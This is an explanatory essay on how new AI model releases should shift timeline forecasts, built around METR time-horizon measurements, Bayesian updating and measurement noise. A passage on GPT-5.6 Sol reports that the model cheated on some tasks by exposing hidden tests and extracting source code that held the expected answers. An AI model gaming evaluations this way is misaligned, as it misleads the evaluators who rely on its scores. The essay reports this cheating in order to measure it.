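# How new model releases should change AI timeline forecasts, and how the choice of reference trajectory shapes the evidence

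## What is an AI timeline forecast, and what can a new model tell it?

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone, such as the full automation of coding at a leading AI company. Forecasters make these forecasts by surveying researchers, following prediction markets, projecting the growth of computing power, or extending the trend of scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Each new language model gives those who rely on a benchmark trend another data point, and usually prompts debate about whether the forecast still holds.

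tdko (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong in August 2025 that OpenAI's new model GPT-5 could complete, four times in five, software tasks that take a skilled human 25 minutes, and another reader called the number "strong evidence against" the fast version of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from that April. Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, agreed in the same thread that progress looked slower than *AI 2027*, but held that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the central path of his fast model. Neither of them disputed the measurement. They held it against different curves, and so the same score counted heavily for one and lightly for the other. How far, then, should a single model's score move a date that lies years away?

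### One forecast, several dates

When a forecaster names a single year, it is almost always a summary of a much wider range of possible dates. In *Timelines Forecast*, the technical companion to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave medians with 80% intervals, which leave a 10% chance on either side. Lifland's median for the arrival of a "superhuman coder" was 2030, and his interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, or from four years before the median to more than twenty years after it. Timeline forecasts tend to extend further on the late side because an unreached milestone cannot arrive before today, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades.

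In a lopsided distribution, the common ways of choosing a single date give different results. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. Forecasters who use a formal model usually run it thousands of times, drawing each of its many uncertain inputs afresh from a range, and collect the resulting dates into a distribution. They can also get a third date by running the model once with every input at its median, which is easier to explain and to draw as a line on a chart.

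A simple example shows how far these can differ. Suppose that in January 2026 a milestone still needs two steps, one after the other. The forecaster gives each step, independently, a 35% chance of taking one year, a 35% chance of taking two years and a 30% chance of taking six years. The totals are as follows.

| Years until the milestone | Probability | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.25% | 12.25% |
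| 3 | 24.5% | 36.75% |
| 4 | 12.25% | 49% |
| 7 | 21% | 70% |
| 8 | 21% | 91% |
| 12 | 9% | 100% |

The mode is three years, or January 2029. Each step has a median of two years, so the run with median inputs gives four years, or January 2030. The median of the whole distribution is seven years, or January 2033, because in slightly more than half of all cases at least one of the two steps takes much longer than its median. The coarse numbers exaggerate the gap between four and seven years a little, since the probability of finishing within four years is 49%. A newspaper could report any of these three dates as the forecast, though all of them reflect the same beliefs.

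According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the old modal year of 2027 from the group behind *AI 2027* with the output of its new model with median inputs, and treated the difference as a change of mind. The group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had also said from the start that it was unsure. *Timelines Forecast* described 2027 as one of the most likely years in its models, which is a much weaker claim than saying the milestone would probably arrive by then.

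Another weakness of a run with median inputs is that some inputs have no meaningful median. In the *AI 2027* model, Lifland put 45% on steady exponential growth, 45% on superexponential growth (each doubling takes less time than the one before) and 10% on growth that slows. A single run has to use one of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to that model, reports that with the old model's other inputs at their medians, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth.

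Forecasters adjust their models' results for whatever the models leave out, and the final judgement is called an all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025, Lifland's run of the new forecasting model gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His 10th and 90th percentiles were then 2027.5 and 2085. He has since moved the median earlier, to mid-2030. Anyone judging whether a new AI release has changed a forecast needs to compare the same kind of date from the same stage of this process.

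### Dates of what?

They also need to be dates of the same event. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These milestones sound alike, but their medians are 69 years apart. Some of the gap arises because full automation requires firms to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. Some of it is probably due to wording, since framing alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

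Three milestones recur in the forecasts that follow *AI 2027*, and their definitions are tighter than the names suggest.

The **superhuman coder (SC)** was the headline milestone in April 2025. It is an AI that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In Lifland and Jurkovic's full definition, the company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

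The **automated coder (AC)** replaced SC as the headline milestone in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the forecasting model, AC is reached when AI working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI. AC is easier to reach than SC because it doesn't require thirtyfold speed or a thirtyfold headcount. Comparing an SC date from 2025 with an AC date from 2026 therefore makes the forecast look as if it had moved earlier than it has.

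**TED-AI**, short for top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the AI Futures Project gives dates for AGI (artificial general intelligence), it means TED-AI. To pass the working test, a system with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare would have to be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not all of them at once.

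Forecasters cannot directly measure progress toward any of these milestones today, so they need a proxy that rises as the milestone approaches. Since 2025, they have usually used the time horizon.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the time horizon metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

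The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster.

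METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an estimate. The AI model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

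Next METR fits a curve to each model's results. Success is likely on short tasks and unlikely on long ones, and a logistic curve, which has the shape of a smooth S, describes the fall from one to the other:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the value METR estimates. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by a factor of four to six in the original study.

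GPT-5's published time horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points are enough to recover the whole curve, and β is about 0.81 (with natural logarithms). The curve gives GPT-5 about a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore still complete some longer tasks, and it fails a fair number of tasks that take a person twenty minutes.

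Much of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, corrects misreadings of the number. The horizon does not measure how long an AI can work unattended; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A series of a thousand one-hour problems is not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one. A 50% success rate does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

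An AI's time horizon also depends on which humans it is compared with. METR's testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When METR tried the method on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the same AI could have a horizon of an hour or of several minutes depending on whose times are used.

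In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an independent statistical study, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give a general definition of the time horizon. If p(t) is a model's success rate on tasks that take humans time t, its q-time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = q. They also point out that METR computes each model's horizon from its successes and failures alone. Release dates are used only to plot the horizons in order. The rising trend is therefore a real finding about the data rather than a product of the method, and the method does not guarantee that the next model will fall on the same line.

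### From a horizon to a date

The points did rise, and quite regularly. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against release date, for models from 2019 to early 2025, they found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and T is the doubling time. If H₀ is GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025 and T is 170 days, the formula gives a horizon of 25 × 2^(365/170), or about 111 minutes, a year later.

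Forecasters mostly use it in reverse, to estimate when the horizon will reach some target. The time remaining is T times the number of doublings left. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly 400 times 25 minutes, so getting there from 25 minutes takes 8.65 doublings. At 170 days each, that is 1,470 days, a little over four years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used the same doubling time and target, and arrived at four years.

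A surprising score matters much more if it is a sign that the rate of progress has changed, though a single score is a poor guide to whether it has. If GPT-5 had managed 50 minutes instead of 25, the forecast date would have moved one doubling, or 170 days, earlier, with the rate held fixed. If the doubling time had been four months, the wait would have shrunk from four years to just under three.

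Getting from a release to a forecast therefore takes two inferences, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. The first is from the model's score to the current rate of progress. This inference is uncertain because horizon estimates have wide error bars (METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 at 50% success ran from about one hour to four and a half), developers optimise models for different things, and a point below the line may mean a slowdown or just a weaker model. The GPT-5 argument was about this first inference. The reader compared 25 minutes with a published curve that was at four hours by the end of 2025, and nobody discussed how long a horizon full coding automation would require.

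The second link, from the rate to the milestone date, depends on whether doublings will keep taking the same time and on what time horizon the milestone requires. Forecasters who agree about the rate can disagree widely about the required horizon. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median requirement was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Both started from a doubling time of four and a half months, and no benchmark result from 2025 could have settled their disagreement about the horizon. Ten years is 80 times a month and a half, or 6.3 doublings, so if the doubling time stays constant, that disagreement alone puts their dates about 28 months apart.

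In the April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project revised both links. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of new measurements. He also cut the 80% horizon that he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because he was impressed by what Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could do. This second change does not alter the trend line, but at a constant four-month doubling time it brings the forecast forward by about six months.

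Some authors stop before the second link. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to estimate when the horizon will reach a working day, week, month and year. It presents these dates as extrapolations, separate from any forecast of when AI will replace software products. Redwood Research went further and judged that research at AI companies might start to speed up substantially at horizons of about a month, though it had little confidence in a trend extrapolated over four years. In a note on the limits of its metric, METR (2026) asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, given the same amount of feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. It concluded that the question has no right answer, because its test suite contains no tasks in which the AI has to go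 back and forth with a human.

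## How far should one release move a forecast?

A forecaster who believes that time horizons are rising already expects the next leading model to beat the last one. When it does, the forecast should change only to the extent that the improvement was larger or smaller than expected. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two competing hypotheses it is easiest to use in its odds form:

odds after the release = odds before the release × likelihood ratio

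The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed score is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the score was three times as probable under fast progress, the odds of fast progress rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a 75% chance. A score equally probable under both hypotheses does not change the odds, however impressive the model is.

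### From o3 to GPT-5

Suppose that in the summer of 2025 a forecaster is undecided whether the 50% time horizon doubles every seven months, roughly METR's long-run figure, or every four. OpenAI released o3, its previous leading model, on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 3.7 months later. In that time the horizon should grow by 3.7/7 = 0.53 doublings at the slower rate and 3.7/4 = 0.93 at the faster one. METR's first estimates were 92 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, an increase of log₂(137/92) = 0.57 doublings.

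That is much closer to the slower prediction, but how much it counts depends on how far a score can stray from the true trend. Assume that the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of half a doubling. The likelihood ratio in favour of the slower rate is then

exp( [(0.57 − 0.93)² − (0.57 − 0.53)²] / 2σ² ) ≈ 1.3

A forecaster who started at even odds should now put 56% on the slower rate. Getting from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes to a working month requires 8.65 doublings, as calculated in the previous section. That would take 61 months at the slower rate and 35 at the faster. If the starting point stays fixed, moving from 50% to 56% lengthens the average wait by about seven weeks, from 47.6 to 49.2 months.

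In January 2026 METR re-estimated both models on a larger and partly corrected set of tasks, and got 121 minutes for o3 and 214 for GPT-5. That widened the gap to 0.82 doublings, and the same calculation now gives 1.2 to 1 in favour of the faster rate. The evidence changed direction five months after the release, although neither model had changed. The result also depends on the assumed error.

| Assumed error (standard deviation) | First figures | Revised figures |
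|---|---|---|
| 0.25 doublings | 2.7 to 1 for the slower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the faster rate |
| 0.5 doublings | 1.3 to 1 for the slower rate | 1.2 to 1 for the faster rate |
| 1 doubling | 1.06 to 1 for the slower rate | 1.04 to 1 for the faster rate |

GPT-5's result is useful evidence to someone who assumes an error of a quarter of a doubling, but almost no evidence to someone who assumes an error of a whole doubling. METR's 95% intervals help to choose between these assumptions. In the first series, they imply a standard error of about 0.45 doublings for o3 and 0.52 for GPT-5. If those errors were independent, the error in the gap between the two models would be about 0.7 doublings. But both models attempted the same tasks, so a set of tasks that is too easy raises both estimates, and part of the error cancels out. A correlation of about 0.5 would reduce the error to 0.5 doublings, while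 reducing it to 0.25 would require a correlation near 0.9. Models also scatter around any trend for reasons unrelated to measurement, such as how large and expensive a model the developer chose to build, so an error of 0.5 is, if anything, a low estimate.

With equal errors on both sides, the likelihood ratio depends only on how far the score falls from the midpoint between the two predictions. Here the midpoint is 0.73 doublings, which on METR's first figures would have put GPT-5 at 152 minutes. That would have been a record, two-thirds above o3, but a forecaster who started at even odds would have stayed there. GPT-5's actual score was 15 minutes lower. In November 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's successor model for coding, and described it as an on-trend improvement. Although this horizon was longer than GPT-5's, a forecaster who had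 trusted the trend had no reason to change their dates.

GPT-5 would have needed a horizon of about seven hours to favour the faster rate by 10 to 1. Waiting is a more practical way to get evidence that strong, because the two rates' predictions keep separating, while the error in comparing two models stays about the same however far apart they are released. After 3.7 months the predictions are 0.4 doublings apart, and even a score exactly on one of them favours that rate by only 1.4 to 1. After ten months they are 1.07 doublings apart, and a score exactly on one of them favours that rate by 10 to 1.

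People are not good at adjusting their forecasts by such small amounts. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, using a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they will adjust too much on the day of a launch and too little after a year of consistent results.

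### Updates a forecaster can see coming

It follows from the same rule that no forecaster should expect, on average, to be moved. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is a result that may or may not occur. The forecaster's probability of H today is the average of the probabilities they would hold after learning whether E occurs, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

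The forecaster gives even odds to the two doubling times, and the next release is 3.7 months away. With an error of half a doubling, the chance that this release shows a gain of more than one doubling is 44% at the faster rate and 17% at the slower one, or 31% overall. Such a gain would raise the probability of the faster rate from 50% to 72%; otherwise, the probability would fall to 40%. The rise is larger than the fall but less likely, so the expected probability stays at 50%.

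This rules out the common argument that a strong model is a sign of fast progress and a weak one is a sign that the laboratories are hiding their best work. Yudkowsky's example of the same reasoning comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote in 1631 about witch trials in which a wicked life proved the accused guilty and a virtuous life proved that she was pretending. Laboratories may well hold models back, which would make a weak public release less informative. But if a strong release would have raised the forecaster's probability of fast progress, a weak one has to lower it by some amount.

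Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies the principle to new models. He had noticed that each time a model like GPT-4 appeared, many people became much more worried about AI, including people who had every reason to expect such a model. He advises updating now on what one expects to see later. He had made the mistake himself. In April 2023 he read a paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. A friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming soon, and he hadn't doubted it, so the paper had only made the prospect more vivid.

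Forecasters of AI timelines can check their forecast before a release by imagining the most likely result and asking what date they would give after seeing it. If that date is a year earlier than their current forecast, and no other plausible result would move them about as far in the other direction, they should move the forecast earlier now.

The principle constrains only the average change. In the example above, the forecaster can consistently be 69% sure that the next release will lower their probability of the faster rate, because in the other 31% of cases that probability would rise by more than twice as much. But the principle does limit how likely a large rise can be. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold, because the average of their later probabilities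 would then exceed the present one. A forecaster who gives full coding automation a 10% chance by the end of 2028 should therefore think it at most 20% likely that they will ever put it at 50%.

Forecast dates drift predictably for a related reason. In the two-step example from the previous section, the average wait for the milestone was 5.7 years from January 2026. There was a 51% chance that the milestone would not arrive within four years, in which case the average date would move to 8.3 years from the start. The forecaster therefore knew in advance that the date was slightly more likely than not to move later. The 49% chance of arrival within four years, after an average wait of three, offsets this and keeps the overall average at 5.7 years. A forecaster whose date slips year after year may have been too optimistic, but even a good forecast slips somewhat whenever the milestone fails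 to arrive early.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had stated a more personal version of the rule in 1984, as the reflection principle. If someone supposes that tomorrow they will assign probability r to a hypothesis, then on that supposition they should assign it r today:

P_today(H | P_tomorrow(H) = r) = r

This assumes that the forecaster will know more tomorrow and reason no worse. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) treats the principle as a case of deferring completely to an adviser, and amends it for cases where the later self has lost information. People should then believe what they expect their later self would believe if it also had their present evidence. A forecaster who expects to be swayed by a polished launch demonstration has the opposite problem, because their later self will have more information but worse judgement. They shouldn't adopt that excitement in advance.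 They would do better to write down beforehand which scores would change their forecast and by how much.

### How much changing one's mind is too much?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the same principle into a test of how much a forecaster should change their mind over time. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and they measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the two are linked:

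expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

This follows from conservation. If tomorrow's probability q averages p, the average of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), equals the same amount.

In the example of a gain above or below one doubling, the forecaster starts at 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The forecast has a 30.8% chance of rising by 0.218 and a 69.2% chance of falling by 0.097, so the expected movement is 0.308 × 0.218² + 0.692 × 0.097², or about 0.021. Uncertainty after the release averages 0.229, which is lower by the same 0.021. The forecaster should therefore expect this result to remove about a twelfth of their uncertainty about which rate is right.

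A forecaster who starts at 50%, updates rationally and eventually learns the answer has an expected total movement of 0.25, regardless of the number of releases along the way. Someone who swings between 40% and 60% with every new model adds 0.04 (0.2 squared) each time, so six swings add up to 0.24 and leave them no closer to an answer. Still, some rational forecasters will move much more than expected because of unlucky evidence. For a single record that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can reject rational updating at the 95% level only when total movement passes 2.07, which would take 52 such swings. Based on their simulations, the true threshold is probably nearer 1.31, which would still take 33 swings.

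The test is much stronger with many records. The pair applied it to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so overreaction seems to be partly a personal habit.

The test works for probabilities of events that either happen or don't, but not for a series of average dates alone, because any sequence of averages could be reasonable if the forecaster's range were wide enough. A move from 2030 to 2034 may be excessive for someone who was sure of the date to within two years and trivial for someone whose range ran to 2085. For averages, expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, so a critic would need the whole distribution. A forecaster's probability that a fixed milestone arrives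 by a fixed date is therefore a much better guide to whether they overreact to new models than their headline year.

### Several releases, one piece of evidence

Likelihood ratios from several releases can be multiplied only if the errors in their scores are unrelated once the rate of progress is given. If so, five results as strong as GPT-5's first figures, each with a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, would multiply to about 3.4 to 1. If the errors have a correlation of ρ between each pair, n scores provide only as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of one half, five releases count as 1.7, and the combined ratio falls from 3.4 to 1.5.

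One reason for the correlation is that the models attempt the same tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the figures for all five of the 2025 models in its comparison rose, by between 7% and 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A forecaster who had counted the five models as separate confirmations of a rate would have seen all five figures rise together. Consecutive gains also share a model. If METR's figure for GPT-5 was too low, the gain from o3 looks too small and the gain to the next model too large, so a single error may produce an apparent slowdown followed by a spurt.

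Models from one company are often closely related. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt thought that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model (the underlying network that first learns to predict text) than its predecessors were. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an incremental development of GPT-5. If OpenAI had made a poor decision about that shared base, all the models built on it would have suffered, and their disappointing scores would be one piece of bad news about one company.

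Results from different companies can also be dependent. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written in response to the January 2026 revision, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success on practice tasks) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If this is right, many of the recent fast results had the same cause, because every leading laboratory was rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. A dozen such results are strong evidence that the technique works, but much weaker evidence that horizons will keep doubling every four months until 2028.

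The 2025 data alone were not enough to distinguish a temporary boost from a lasting change. Greenblatt noted that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, but that a single jump at o3, followed by growth near the historical rate, would also explain the data. In the same month, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. These readings are compatible because a jump in April raises the average for the whole year, and people who started their comparison at o3 left the jump out.

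### Records and quiet months

Charts of AI progress often show only the models that set a record. METR classed 17 of the 33 models in its original series as state of the art. Leaving out the rest makes sense for following the frontier, since a small, cheap model with a short horizon doesn't show that progress has slowed. But a model can set a record because of a lucky measurement error as well as by being better, so record scores tend to be too high. If five equally capable models are tested, each with an independent error of half a doubling, the best score will on average be about 0.58 doublings too high, which makes the measured horizon about 50% too long. With ten models, the best score will on average be 0.77 doublings too high.

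A constant exaggeration would not change the slope of the trend. But if the number of models tested rises from five a year to ten, the records gain an extra 0.19 doublings, which at a seven-month doubling time looks like a little over a month of additional progress. The larger problem is that the records leave out disappointing models. For example, Anthropic, a leading laboratory, released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 between o3 and GPT-5. They scored 75 and 86 minutes on METR's first suite, both below o3. One remedy is to decide which releases count as serious attempts at the frontier before their scores are known, and then include all of them.

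Periods without a release are also evidence. Suppose that under one hypothesis a breakthrough is near and there is a 10% chance each month of a very large jump in time horizons, while under another the chance is 1%. A month without a jump has a probability of 90% under the first and 99% under the second, which favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. After a year of such months, the ratio is 0.99¹² / 0.9¹², or 3.1 to 1. A forecaster who updates only on release days will miss this evidence and may then have to make a year's worth of adjustment at once, which looks to others like an overreaction to the latest model.

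This works only if someone would have noticed a jump. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. In 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. If only half of all jumps would have shown up on its chart, the year without a recorded jump is evidence of 1.7 to 1 instead of 3.1 to 1.

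### Was it an overreaction to one model?

Greenblatt wrote his assessment of 2025 just after GPT-5 came out, and roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. A reader asked why this wasn't an overreaction to a single model, since OpenAI might have released the smallest model that could match its competitors, or wanted to put pressure on Anthropic's prices or avoid alarming the public. In another comment on Redwood Research's blog, before the release, a reader had pointed out that OpenAI had announced a stronger experimental system for mathematics that it did not plan to release for many months. GPT-5 might therefore be well behind the company's best work, though the same reader thought it would still be informative if it turned out unexpectedly good or bad.

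The objection is right about whether horizons double every four months or every seven. The score was worth 1.3 to 1 under most reasonable settings, and it switched to favoring the other doubling time when METR revised its tasks. Anyone who changed their date by years because of that comparison overreacted.

Redwood Research said that most of the change did not come from GPT-5, and that the release was only the occasion for writing up the year. But the release also tested a more specific possibility. Greenblatt had earlier thought there were reasonably good arguments that a great expansion of reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a 50% horizon of eight hours by the time of GPT-5. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings above o3's first figure, and GPT-5's horizon was 0.57 doublings above it. That result favours an expectation of 0.73 doublings, the midpoint of the two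 steady rates, over the eight-hour prediction by about 5 to 1, even if the error has a standard deviation of a whole doubling. With a standard deviation of half a doubling, the ratio is more than 600 to 1, but a normal distribution is unreliable that far from its centre.

The question came before the score, which matters because anyone who already knows a score can easily find some prediction that it contradicts. A large likelihood ratio against a prediction that nobody took seriously should not move anyone's forecast.

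The reader's commercial explanation still limits what GPT-5 alone could show. Suppose that, even if the expansion had worked as well as hoped, there was a 30% chance OpenAI would have released a model about as good as GPT-5. The observed score would then be at least 30% as probable under the breakthrough as under steady progress, so it could favor steady progress by at most 3.3 to 1, however precise METR's measurement was. If three companies had each made that choice independently, the limit would rise to 37 to 1. Their decisions were surely not independent, since they watched one another and faced similar costs, so the real limit lies somewhere in between. A year in which no company produced a very large jump could therefore justify a bigger change to the forecast than GPT-5 could by itself.

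## How well does a new model's score show where AI stands?

A forecaster can weigh a new score correctly and still go wrong if the score is a poor measurement. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from one to four and a half hours, a little over two doublings. If horizons double every four months, that result would fit either a model typical of March 2025 or one typical of December 2025. Most of METR's intervals since then have been wider.

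| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Width in months, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 1 to 4.5 h | 2.2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 3.7 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 2.7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 3.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | 9.8 | 39 |
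| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 h | – | – | – |

Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, replied that with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, nobody could tell a real acceleration from a statistical artefact. He quoted David Rein of METR, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

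GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has three rows because it cheated on some tasks and its score depends on how METR counts those attempts. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another, Sol extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

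Forecasters want to know how often Sol would have succeeded without cheating. Counting every cheated attempt as a failure assumes that it never would have on those attempts, while counting them all as successes assumes that it always would have. The two estimates differ by 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a model is dangerous. But a forecaster who then adds Sol to the chart as another model that followed the trend is counting the trend twice, because METR's conclusion already relied partly on it.

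### Too few long tasks

METR estimates a model's horizon by finding the task length at which the model goes from succeeding to failing, so it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to a report in The Decoder cited by Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview extend to 66 and 55 hours. METR has no tasks that long, so these upper ends come from extending a curve it fitted to shorter tasks.

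Repeating attempts at the same task adds little information, because the results are usually the same. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases all of an AI's attempts at a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Five tasks with several attempts each therefore provide only slightly more information than five tasks with one attempt each. A model that can do half of all 16-hour tasks has a 37.5% chance of solving at least four or at most one of five randomly chosen ones, and so appearing to have a success rate of at least 80% or at most 20%.

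The shortage used to be among shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were competing.

A few tasks can greatly change a single model's score. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and in March METR (2026) recalculated models' 50% horizons without them. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that reward optimisation. On four of these, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is probably just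 unusually good at optimisation, and this added almost five hours to its horizon.

METR's February 2026 progress report described the suite as nearly saturated. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, and according to Nguyen and Fithian's October paper, the chart ended there.

### Two revisions in early 2026

METR had already enlarged the suite once. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and it moved the tests to different software. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. METR reports that the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But it has measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks and relies on estimated times for the rest.

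When METR reran the old tasks on the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Adding the new tasks raised it to 121 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes between versions to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs, although o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old software.

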